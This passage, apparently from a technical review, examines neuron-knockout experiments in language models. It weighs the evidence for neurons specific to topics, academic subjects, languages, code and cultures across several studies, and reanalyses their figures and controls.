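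The topics in the second test were similar. Articles about athletes and artists are both biographies, full of names, dates and places, so the model probably needs many of the same neurons for both. Similarity explains the first test's result less easily, because insults in a comment section have little in common with Wikipedia articles about athletes. But the first test was smaller. With 150 prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with 3.5 for 800 prompts. The test could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy, though the loss is a more sensitive measure.

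The first hypothesis still holds despite these objections, at least for the model and texts that Helm-Burger used, since both noise and scaling can weaken a model gradually. His second result supports only the narrow conclusion that impairing these particular groups in these ways harmed the tested topics about equally. It does not show that GPT-2 XL has no topic-specific neuron groups. That broader conclusion may still be right for topics of this kind, since Armstrong and colleagues later found little separation between academic subjects in a controlled experiment.

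### Neuron Shapley values as a better way to choose

Helm-Burger himself planned to repeat the test with a better selection method. He had come across Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, who had in his view developed the same basic idea much better. Their method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. The players here are neurons, and the winnings are the network's performance *V* on whatever the researcher wants to measure. For a network of *n* neurons, the value of neuron *i* is

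φᵢ = average over all orders of [*V*(earlier neurons and *i*) − *V*(earlier neurons)]

The neurons join the network one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement it brings. Averaging this credit over all *n*! possible orders removes the advantage of joining early or late.

The Shapley calculation captures the contributions of redundant neurons, which ordinary knockouts miss. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to raise accuracy on chemistry from 25% to 65%. Whichever is added first gets credit for the 40-point gain, and the other gets none. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 20 points.

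A large network has too many possible orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values. They remove neurons from the intact network in a random order, record the loss at each step, and average over many such orders. They stop going through an order once the network is too damaged to perform, and stop sampling a neuron once it is clear whether it is among the most important. Each shortcut makes the calculation roughly ten times faster. They remove a neuron by replacing its output with its average, which avoids the noise added in Helm-Burger's test.

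They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, or pattern detectors applied across a whole image. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

For single image classes, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on the class alone and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 remaining filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on carousels to 8%. For each of the four classes they tested (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells), removing 40 filters severely damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact.

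That is strong evidence that the damage was not general, but it could still have extended to a few related classes. The network distinguishes 1,000 classes, so even if removing the zebra filters had also destroyed its ability to recognize ten other animals, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A damage matrix would have shown such losses.

The Shapley value could also measure topic specificity. If *V* is the accuracy on athletes minus the average accuracy on artists and companies, a neuron's value is its value for athletes minus the average of its values for artists and companies. A neuron that helps equally with all three scores zero, however important it is. Ghorbani and Zou used a similar combined measure, the attackers' success rate minus the network's accuracy on clean images, to find filters that adversaries exploit.

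At the end of his grant, Helm-Burger was adapting their code to the feed-forward layers of transformers. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, about 18 times as many as Inception-v3 has filters, so the calculation would have taken considerably more compute. The adapted code would have improved the choice of neurons, but he intended to reuse the same datasets, so the topics to be separated would still have been athletes, artists and companies.

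## Later knockouts of academic subjects and text topics

Since 2022, researchers have tried topic knockouts on newer models. Where they measured both kinds of damage, the target usually suffered more than other topics, but seldom alone. They interpret this in very different ways. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that academic subjects have no dedicated neurons, while Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, describe sets of neurons specialized for mathematics, medicine and code. The main experiments are:

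| Study | Model | Neurons silenced | Random control | Target damage | Off-target damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 3.4% on average | None | 20% of next-token accuracy, fixed in advance | From large losses to slight gains |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 13 per question | Same number | 28% of the right answer's probability | 5% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 2% | Same number | 12.1 to 18.1 points of accuracy | 3.1 to 7.6 points |
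| Zhou and colleagues | Six mixture-of-experts models | 10% of each layer | Same number | Code and mathematics scores fall almost to zero | Not measured |
| *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* | Qwen3.8-27B | About 4% | At least as many in every layer | The model names the wrong topic | The model still names the pattern, in selected cases |

The units differ from row to row, so a larger number does not mean a more specific knockout.

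### How flat the "flat" matrix is

Armstrong and colleagues tested chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 neurons between them. They sorted about 1,000 multiple-choice questions into four areas:

- quantitative subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic
- biomedical subjects, such as anatomy, biology, chemistry and clinical knowledge
- humanities and social sciences, such as history, law, philosophy and economics
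- elementary science

For each area, they silenced the 2% of neurons with the highest domain share and subtracted the damage done by a random control. No neuron had a domain share above 0.60, although a simple classifier could identify the area from the model's activations more than 85% of the time.

Silencing an area's own group lowered accuracy in that area by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the model, while silencing another area's group lowered it by 3.1 to 7.6 points. The averages therefore differ by at least 4.5 points in every model, although Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrices flat.

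The paper also gives 2.4 as the highest ratio of target to off-target damage in any model, which doesn't fit these ranges. One of the models must have the off-target average of 3.1 points, and its target average is at least 12.1, so its ratio is at least 3.9. Either the maximum ratio or one of the averages must be wrong.

The gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages is a safer guide here than their ratio because it does not depend on the random control. Each column of the matrix has one control value, which is subtracted from every cell in that column, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. For example, averages of 18.1 and 7.6 points give a gap of 10.5 points and a ratio of 2.4. If the random neurons had done 5 points more damage, the averages would be 13.1 and 2.6 and the ratio would be 5.0, but the gap would still be 10.5 points. Armstrong and colleagues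 drew only one random set per experiment, so chance could have affected the ratio.

It is harder to tell which groups produced the gap. The paper describes the first three groups as doing similar damage to their own areas and to the others. Silencing the elementary science group did more harm in every area, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the general vocabulary and common sense that its questions require. But the gap averages at least 4.5 points over the four groups, so the four gaps total at least 18 points. If the first three groups had no gap, the elementary science group must have harmed its own area by at least 18 points more than the others. If that group had no gap, the other three must have averaged at least 6 points. At least one group therefore damaged its own area more than the rest. Individual results are too noisy to show which, because each area other than elementary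 science had only about 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points.

None of this shows that the models have neurons dedicated to academic subjects. In the earlier calculation with randomly spread weights, picking the neurons that mattered most for chemistry produced a ratio of about 8, even though no neuron was dedicated to chemistry. The conclusion of Armstrong and colleagues can therefore be right even though the matrices are weakly topic-specific rather than "flat".

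The broad areas may also have hidden narrower groups. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1.0 on law questions and 0.1 on everything else. If law makes up a quarter of the humanities questions, the neuron's mean activation there is 0.325, and its humanities share is 0.325 ÷ 0.625 = 0.52, below the 0.60 threshold. If law replaced the humanities as an area, the neuron's law share would be 1.0 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might reveal more structure, and that methods based on gradients or relevance might find neurons that activation misses.

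We can learn little from the small overlap between the groups, because ranking neurons by domain share keeps it low, as explained earlier. Two random groups, each containing 2% of the neurons, would share about 1.0% of their combined neurons. The biomedical and elementary science groups shared 1.2% to 1.6%, but every other pair shared 0.15% or less, far below chance.

### Related subjects fall together

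Pochinkov and colleagues used many more topics. They chose neurons in a chat version of Mistral 7B by comparing activations on specialized texts with activations on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Some of the specialized texts were parts of the Pile, such as biomedical papers, court documents and chat logs, and others were instructions about biology, physics or chemistry. They silenced enough neurons to cut next-token accuracy on the targeted type of text by 20%, then tested the model on all the other texts and on MMLU questions from individual subjects.

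The damage often spread to related subjects. Silencing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, substantially lowered scores in professional medicine, medical genetics, clinical knowledge, anatomy, college biology and college chemistry. Silencing the biology neurons harmed high school biology. Whether such a knockout counts as topic-specific depends on which subjects are compared. The PubMed Central knockout might seem topic-specific when compared with law, but not when compared with anatomy. Because it also damaged chemistry, it is especially unsuitable for removing only medical knowledge.

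Three collections did not follow this pattern:

- **FreeLaw**, a collection of court documents. Silencing its neurons had little effect on other texts or on MMLU's professional law questions.
- **EuroParl**, the proceedings of the European Parliament. Silencing its neurons had little effect on questions about government and politics.
- **PhilPapers**, a collection of philosophy papers. Silencing its neurons harmed EuroParl much more than silencing EuroParl's own neurons did.

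Pochinkov and colleagues list these as failures, but the FreeLaw result is arguably the most specific. The model became worse at predicting court documents and little else. It may have lost their style, citations and standard phrases, which someone can know without knowing much law. This is a weakness of choosing neurons from running text when the aim is to remove knowledge. The PhilPapers result is stronger evidence against the method, because disabling EuroParl's own neurons should harm performance on EuroParl more than disabling any other group does. The reason may be that the EuroParl texts are in many languages, so losing any PhilPapers neurons that handle languages other than English would matter there too.

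Silencing the code neurons raised the score on abstract algebra to 118% of its original value. If the intact model got 30% of the questions right, the score would have risen by 5.4 percentage points, which is small for a hard subject where the model may be guessing much of the time.

Pochinkov and colleagues did not silence random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was general. They did compare the neuron groups with those from an untrained copy of the model, and the untrained groups overlapped in similar patterns. Training reduced most overlaps, but groups for similar texts kept or increased theirs, such as those for the two PubMed collections and a set of medical grant descriptions, or those for Ubuntu users' chat logs and Hacker News posts. These changes are better evidence of shared processing than the initial pattern is.

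*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how related subjects are without disabling any neurons. For each text, the researchers recorded which coordinates of a layer's state in Qwen2.5-0.5B rose and fell together, then averaged these patterns by subject. The averages for every pair of the ten subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. On this measure, the subjects share a large common pattern and differ only slightly.

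The same study found a "STEM neuron" by fixing individual coordinates at values from −2 to 2 and checking how often the model's answers changed. Fixing one coordinate changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences. That coordinate is one of the 896 numbers in the layer's state, not a feed-forward neuron, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Searching many coordinates for the most selective one will produce some large ratios by chance. The model may also have assigned lower probabilities to its science answers, which would make them easier to change.

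### Removing the neurons that serve every question

Chen and colleagues show how strongly the result depends on the selection method. For each of 552 high school questions in six subjects, they found a small set of neurons in a chat version of Llama-2-7B and set them to zero. They then measured the change in the right answer's probability on that question and on random questions from other subjects. An extended version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives the average changes in percent:

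| Selection method | Same question | Other subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.05 |
| High activation | −45.44 | −45.14 | 0.30 |
| Earlier attribution method | −85.70 | −85.34 | 0.36 |
| Full method without the discount for shared neurons | −82.82 | −74.09 | 8.73 |
| Full method without the removal of common neurons | −59.34 | −33.59 | 25.75 |
| Full method | −27.65 | −4.95 | 22.70 |

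The most active neurons were important, but equally so for every subject. The earlier attribution method, which scores neurons by integrated gradients alone, found neurons that were even more important but no more specific to a subject. A clear difference between subjects appeared only after Chen and colleagues discounted neurons that contribute to many questions.

Removing the remaining common neurons raised the ratio of target to off-target damage from 1.8 to 5.6 but slightly lowered the difference between them. The full method, which includes this last step, is better if the model must keep its other abilities, but it leaves most of the target intact.

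A fall in the right answer's probability does not always change the model's answer. Silencing the neurons chosen by the earlier attribution method lowered that probability by 86% on average but turned only 3.8% of right answers into wrong ones. With the full method, the probability fell less, but 18.2% of right answers became wrong. The likely reason is that the earlier method's set included neurons that promote every option letter. Silencing those neurons makes A, B, C and D all less probable, but the right letter can still be the most probable of the four. The full method changed the choice between letters more often, which is closer to what a subject knockout should do.

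These results don't show that Llama-2-7B has chemistry neurons. Chen and colleagues chose the neurons separately for each question and measured the target damage on that question, not on new questions in the subject. The 13 or so neurons that matter for one question about half-lives may not matter for other chemistry questions. Testing on the question used to choose the neurons also tends to overstate the effect.

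Chen and colleagues also pooled the neurons by subject for another test. They predicted the answers to new questions from the gradients of these pooled neurons alone, with an accuracy of 96% in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, almost matching the whole model's accuracy. But each subject had only about 20 questions, and the wrong options came from other subjects, so recognizing which option sounded like chemistry, for example, would often have been enough. They did not silence the pooled groups, which would have been the most direct test of subject neurons.

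### Large losses without an off-target test

It is easy to severely damage performance on a target topic. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), silencing the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered performance on medical tasks by 20%, and silencing 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The paper presents this as evidence that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. But highly active neurons can be important for everything, as the results of Chen and colleagues show, so the loss of medical performance alone doesn't show that these neurons are specific to medicine.

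The experiment of Zhou and colleagues is much larger and includes good controls, but it has the same gap. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. The researchers scored a neuron's importance for a domain as

√(sum over all tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output weights

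This score improves on activation alone because it includes how much the neuron can add to the residual stream. Zhou and colleagues computed the scores from 64 documents for each of nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They then zeroed the highest-scoring 10% of neurons in every layer for one kind of text at a time.

Silencing the code neurons lowered scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, from as high as 98%. Silencing the mathematics neurons left scores of at most 1.1% on a test of word problems and 7.6% on a harder test. Silencing a random 10% of neurons lowered the score on any task by at most 15.9 percentage points, so the models need the selected neurons for these tasks.

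Zhou and colleagues tested each knockout only on tasks from the matching domain, so it is unknown whether the silenced neurons are needed only for those tasks. They do not report, for example, how silencing the code neurons affected performance on medical tasks. There is good reason to expect substantial damage to other domains. The importance score involves no comparison between domains, so a neuron that is vital to every domain ranks near the top in all of them, and the researchers left shared neurons in the groups they silenced.

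When each group contained 6.25% of neurons instead of 10%, groups for different kinds of text shared 15% to 24% of their neurons on average, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Two groups from different samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74%, so the selection depends strongly on the domain. However, only 28% to 40% of a group's neurons, on average, belonged to no other group. Some of this sharing doesn't weaken that conclusion, because several domains had two groups, one for multiple-choice questions and one for tasks requiring written answers.

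The near-zero scores are also weak evidence that the removed neurons were specific to code or mathematics. A program usually fails if it contains a single serious error, and a long calculation can go wrong at any step, so general damage alone can reduce these scores to zero. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of neurons from Qwen3-30B, scores on both programming tests and the harder mathematics test fell to 0.61% or less.

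The format of the tasks used to choose the neurons also affects the result. In Qwen3.5-35B, silencing neurons chosen using Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score on a Chinese multiple-choice test from 84.4% to 37.4%, while silencing neurons chosen using Chinese writing tasks lowered it only to 76.8%. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from losing the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

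The medical test, whose questions are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", is the weakest evidence. Qwen1.5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to as much as 46.4% after a medical knockout. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, and the knockout merely changed which answer it gave most often. Zhou and colleagues exclude this result, but a similar change could account for some of the losses in the other models. Nine of their ten medical knockouts ended below 55.2%, the score for always answering "yes".

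A decisive test would disable the same neuron groups and score the model on every domain after each knockout. Disabling only the neurons that belong to a single domain would then show how much of the damage depends on neurons shared between domains.

### Removing a topic but not a relational pattern

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, by David Nordfors, separates the topic of a text from an abstract pattern such as the tipping point. To choose which neurons to silence, Nordfors ranked those in each layer of Qwen3.8-27B by their contribution to the topic or pattern, then selected the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for about half of its weight. Each silenced set contained 40,000 to 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons.

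One text describes an ecosystem that collapses when stress crosses a critical load. With the ecology neurons silenced, the model labeled the subject biophysics but still identified a critical phenomenon. Another text compares a deadlocked legislature to a pile of grains that jams. With the politics neurons silenced, the model identified it as a text on the physics of amorphous solids. Nordfors suggests that the model defaults to physics because tipping points are usually a physics topic. The wording of the texts may also explain these answers, since the second text is full of physical metaphors.

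The paper shows the topic knockout for only these two texts. It shows the pattern knockout for 14 texts covering four patterns. In all 14, the model lost the pattern and kept the topic, and silencing random neurons had no such effect. On ten English texts, silencing the neurons of a different pattern also left the original pattern in place.

But Nordfors chose the 14 cases from a larger set. Silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern on most of the texts, but sparing the topic as well was "less common", and the paper gives no frequency. The cases prove that a selective knockout is possible on some texts but not that it is typical, and a reader who saw only these cases would greatly overestimate how cleanly the method works. Nordfors calls the mask blunt because zeroing a neuron also removes its contribution to every other pattern and topic.

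Even some of the successful cases are doubtful. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model called the subject of the ecosystem text "Ecological Nonsense" and claimed that the text's terms do not exist in real ecology. An automatic similarity measure counted this as still naming the topic. For a text about competing servers for scientific papers, the model named "network effects" before the knockout, explaining them as a self-reinforcing cycle, and named a "self-feeding loop" afterward. The measure counted this as losing the pattern, though the two answers are similar. A graded score on all the texts would be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on selected ones.

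The experiment also does not compare one topic with another. Silencing the ecology neurons may leave the tipping point intact but still ruin the model's performance on cell biology or politics. The paper releases its neuron sets and texts, so other researchers could run this comparison. However, it does not explain how Nordfors originally mapped the neurons, which makes it difficult to judge whether an ecology neuron responds to the subject or to words like "species".

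### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about interpretation. Chen and colleagues' ratio is 5.6, and if Armstrong and colleagues' averages are right, at least one model they tested must have a ratio of 3.9 or more. These ratios are fairly close, especially since Chen and colleagues measured damage on the same questions they had used for selection. But Armstrong and colleagues emphasize how weak the subject result is because they compare subjects with languages and code, which separate far more cleanly. Chen and colleagues compare their method with others that find no separation.

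One cause of the remaining differences is how broad the topics are. "Humanities" covers everything from history to economics, and its questions may have little in common that they don't also share with biology questions. But a narrower topic does not guarantee a clear effect. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports silencing 3,000 neurons chosen for a single concept, and gives two reasons why this may remove too little to affect the model's recall of facts about it. Knowledge of the concept is spread over many more neurons, so accuracy falls further when more of them are silenced. The silenced neurons may also store knowledge that the test did not require.

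How narrowly the damage falls probably depends more on vocabulary than on academic subject. Armstrong and colleagues argue that questions about cellular respiration and differential equations use the same kind of English, so training on either adjusts many of the same weights. Court documents use more distinctive language, and Pochinkov and colleagues found much narrower damage there. The small groups of neurons for football or abstract algebra vocabulary, mentioned earlier, also fit this explanation. It remains a hypothesis because Armstrong and colleagues examined finished models and did not vary the training texts. A direct test would train models on the same subjects with more or less distinctive wording and compare the effects of the knockouts.

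The studies also silenced very different numbers of neurons. Armstrong and colleagues silenced 9,175 neurons in Mistral-7B, about 700 times as many as Chen and colleagues silenced per question in a model of similar size. Larger groups usually include more of the neurons that other topics need. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, its accuracy on general text had fallen by about 5% when its code accuracy had fallen by 35%, and by about 20% when its code accuracy had fallen by 80%. The ratio of code loss to general loss therefore dropped from 7 to 4. Pochinkov and colleagues saw a similar decline in an image model when they raised the damage to the target from 50% to 80%. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left unchanged, still provided too strong a signal about the target.

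Group size alone does not explain general damage, because silencing even a small number of highly active neurons caused it in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Han and colleagues used attribution to select only 0.1% of neurons to silence, and found that groups for different kinds of task shared 1% to 4.7% of their neurons. No experiment on academic subjects has varied the selection method and the group size independently, so their separate effects are unknown. Researchers could do this with Armstrong and colleagues' models and questions by selecting subject neurons with a contrastive attribution score, silencing groups of several sizes and testing the models on new questions from every subject.

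## Knockouts of languages, code and cultures

Silencing the neurons for a language or for computer code can severely damage a model's performance on that content and leave its performance on other text almost intact. No experiment on academic subjects has found as clear a separation. The separation is clearest when the model only has to predict running text, and weaker when it has to write answers. The code neurons also matter for mathematics, which the damage matrix did not include.

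### Early experiments on language neurons

In 2024, Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons that LAPE had assigned to each language and measured perplexity on recent Wikipedia text. In LLaMA-2-7B, the large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons were silenced. The main exceptions were related languages. Silencing Chinese neurons also affected Japanese, and vice versa, and silencing increasing numbers of French neurons also harmed Spanish. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation strength instead of how often they fired, silencing some groups damaged the wrong language.

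The damage spread further when the 70-billion-parameter model had to write answers to open-ended questions, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The table shows the points lost in each language, minus the loss from silencing random neurons:

| Silenced neurons | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
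| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

Performance in each language fell most when its own neurons were silenced. But silencing the Spanish neurons reduced performance more in French than in Spanish, and silencing the Vietnamese neurons reduced it more in French and Spanish than in Vietnamese. The average loss was 1.38 points on the target language and 0.62 on the others, a ratio of 2.2. This is slightly below the ratio of 2.4 that Armstrong and colleagues treat as evidence against subject neurons, although the two experiments used very different measures. When Le and Li silenced LAPE's neurons in the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they found almost no damage to question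 answering, as described earlier.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether such neurons can control the output language. For each of six languages, they ranked neurons by how well each one's activation alone distinguished texts in that language from texts in the other five. They kept the 1,000 neurons whose high values best indicated the language and the 1,000 whose low values did. They counted 1.36 million neurons in Llama2-7B, almost four times the number in its feed-forward layers, so their "neurons" must include other activations. Most pairs of languages had few neurons in common. In XGLM-564M, every pair shared less than 5%, but in BLOOM-560M, French and Spanish shared 8.4%.

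They fixed each of these neurons at its median value on the target language, rather than silencing it, and let the model write without a prompt. This raised the average share of outputs in the target language from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama2-7B.

The effect on Llama2-7B was larger when the researchers asked it to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%, and the translations were reasonably good. When the prompt named German or Japanese, fixing another language's neurons almost never changed the output language, except that with the Chinese neurons fixed, 96% of the requested Japanese translations came out in Chinese.

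These neurons can therefore determine which language the model writes in, at least when the prompt leaves the choice open, but the experiment doesn't show that they are necessary.

### Languages and code in three newer models

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same test on languages and code as on academic subjects. They silenced the 2% of neurons with the highest domain share for English, Spanish, Chinese or code and measured the rise in NLL on 96 passages of each, minus the rise from silencing random neurons. These are the average results in nats:

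| Model | Target damage | Off-target damage | Difference | Ratio, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 | 1.83 | 152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 | 2.25 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | +0.006 | 3.36 | 562 |

A negative value means silencing the neurons for other content did slightly less harm than silencing random ones. The paper reports ratios of up to 595:1, presumably from unrounded numbers. Such a high ratio results mainly from off-target damage being about zero. Llama has by far the lowest ratio, but the difference between its target and off-target damage is larger than Qwen's.

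The differences themselves are very large. Silencing the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B raised the NLL on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the probability of the true next token by about 5,300. The same knockout raised the NLL on English by 0.013 nats. Armstrong and colleagues used only one random control. Another draw could have changed the ratios enormously, but it could hardly account for damage this large.

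The Chinese result also dominates Mistral's average. The other three groups average 1.63 nats. This weakens the paper's claim that language neurons become more important as models grow, which was already based on only three models, each from a different company.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of the maximum damage caused by silencing the top 2% of neurons, with about 94% in the introduction and an average of 72% in the results section. For Chinese in Mistral, silencing 0.5% of neurons raised the NLL by 6.09 nats, 2% by 8.58 and 5% by 9.03, so silencing a small group causes most of the damage in this case. In every model, the damage was less concentrated for English than for the other three contents, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues finding few English neurons.

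### Code neurons also matter for mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the same knockouts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Silenced neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
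| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. In the damage matrix, silencing the code group had seemed to affect only code, because the other columns covered only English, Spanish and Chinese prose. A mathematics column would have shown a large off-target effect.

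The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The test had 150 problems, so the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 5 points, and the single random control may not be typical. In Qwen, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Armstrong and colleagues call their Qwen results conservative for this reason, but a higher control accuracy makes the effect of the code knockout look larger. The loss in Qwen is 17.3 points compared with the random control and 12 points compared with the intact model. Still, silencing the code group did the most damage in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

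Llama also did much worse without its English neurons (13.3 points below the control) or its Chinese neurons (10 points below). Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Chinese neurons matter for mathematics where the training data contained more mathematics in Chinese. But they only presume what the training data contained, and their own results make this explanation doubtful. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, would be the obvious candidate to have trained on a lot of Chinese mathematics, yet silencing its Chinese neurons lowered its score by only 1.3 points. Because the test had only 150 problems, some of Llama's loss may be noise.

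It is also unclear what code and mathematics share. The neurons might help with reasoning in steps, or just with digits and symbols, which are common in programs. Rewriting the problems with all numbers spelled out would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Cultures

Neurons for a culture are harder to isolate than neurons for a language because texts about a culture are often in its own language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They applied LAPE to Wikipedia to find neurons for six languages, including Danish, Persian and Russian. They then found culture neurons by applying LAPE to texts about the six corresponding cultures, such as proverbs, stories and statements of values from surveys. Removing the language neurons from this second set left what they call pure culture neurons, on average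 56.7% of the culture neurons.

In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as silencing all the culture neurons did. Namazifard and Galke describe the damage to other cultures as minimal and the effect of random knockouts as negligible. They conclude that much cultural knowledge is separate from language.

However, the subtraction may have left some language neurons in. A neuron would count as a pure Danish culture neuron if it responded to informal Danish but rarely fired on encyclopedia articles, or if it narrowly missed the cutoff for language neurons. The test also paired each culture with its own language, so damage to Danish would look the same as damage to knowledge about Denmark. Testing the pure culture neurons on Danish Wikipedia, or on English texts about Denmark, would show which of the two was damaged.

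Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking every question in English. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups, showing things like local food and clothing. A neuron's score was

firing rate for its top culture − firing rate for the runner-up

and for each culture they silenced the top 1% of neurons. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

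| Model | Target culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

In the first two models, the damage was modest but clearly selective. In the third, there was little damage to either the target culture or the others. LAPE found no selective neurons in Qwen, where disabling the neurons it chose raised accuracy by about 0.6 points on both the target culture and the others. This casts further doubt on the pure culture neurons, because Namazifard and Galke used essentially the same formula. The formula separated cultures when each had its own language but failed when all the questions were in English. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

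Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* that counting activations may work badly for finding culture neurons, because few tokens in a text may relate to culture. Almost every token of a Danish text is Danish, for example, but only a few tokens in a text about Denmark may relate to its culture. They therefore scored neurons, including some in attention blocks, by multiplying their activations by their gradients on English questions about everyday life in 16 countries.

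They used two controls to filter out other kinds of neurons. First, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question, which removes neurons that only help with the format. Second, they excluded neurons that scored highly on simple reading exercises whose answer was a country named in the text, because these neurons may only respond to country names.

The remaining "culture-general" neurons made up less than 1% of the total. Silencing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30%. Scores fell even on subjects like family and holidays, although the researchers had selected the neurons using questions on food, work and sport. Scores on two general language tests hardly fell. But those tests require the model to judge sentences it is shown, such as whether two of them mean the same thing, whereas the cultural questions require it to recall facts. The neurons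 may therefore support factual recall in general. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, did fall moderately, which Yamamoto and colleagues attribute to its culture-related questions. Questions about chemistry or astronomy would better test whether the neurons are specific to culture.

They also selected neurons for individual countries. Silencing a country's neurons harmed the model's knowledge of that country's culture and of related cultures, much as silencing Spanish neurons harmed its French.

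### Why languages separate so well

Armstrong and colleagues argue that neurons specialise where the training text differs token by token. When a model trains on Chinese, each update mostly changes the weights that affect its predictions of Chinese tokens. Weights that matter only for English change little. Over billions of tokens, some neurons end up being used only for Chinese. Academic subjects don't separate this way because their texts use much the same English. According to the paper, separate groups form only where script, vocabulary and syntax divide the training data.

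LLaMA-2's written answers give some support to this account. French and Spanish, which have many similar words, were each damaged most by silencing their own neurons and second most by silencing the other's. The same was true of Chinese and Japanese, which share characters. But the pattern is incomplete, because silencing the Japanese neurons also lowered the Indonesian score by 1.05 points.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tested the account more directly by changing one property of the text at a time. It rewrote Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and ran LAPE again, which identified mostly new neurons. Their overlap with the original group, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group, was typically below 0.3, and their overlap with the English group was near zero. Larger models could translate much of the rewritten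 text, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the change in neurons.

Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the groups much less, and overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The researchers then silenced two sets of Hindi neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Silencing the neurons that LAPE selected both with and without shuffling multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Silencing those it selected only with normal word order multiplied perplexity by 1.08, compared with 0.95 for random neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* therefore suggests that script and vocabulary matter much more than syntax, or at least more than word order.

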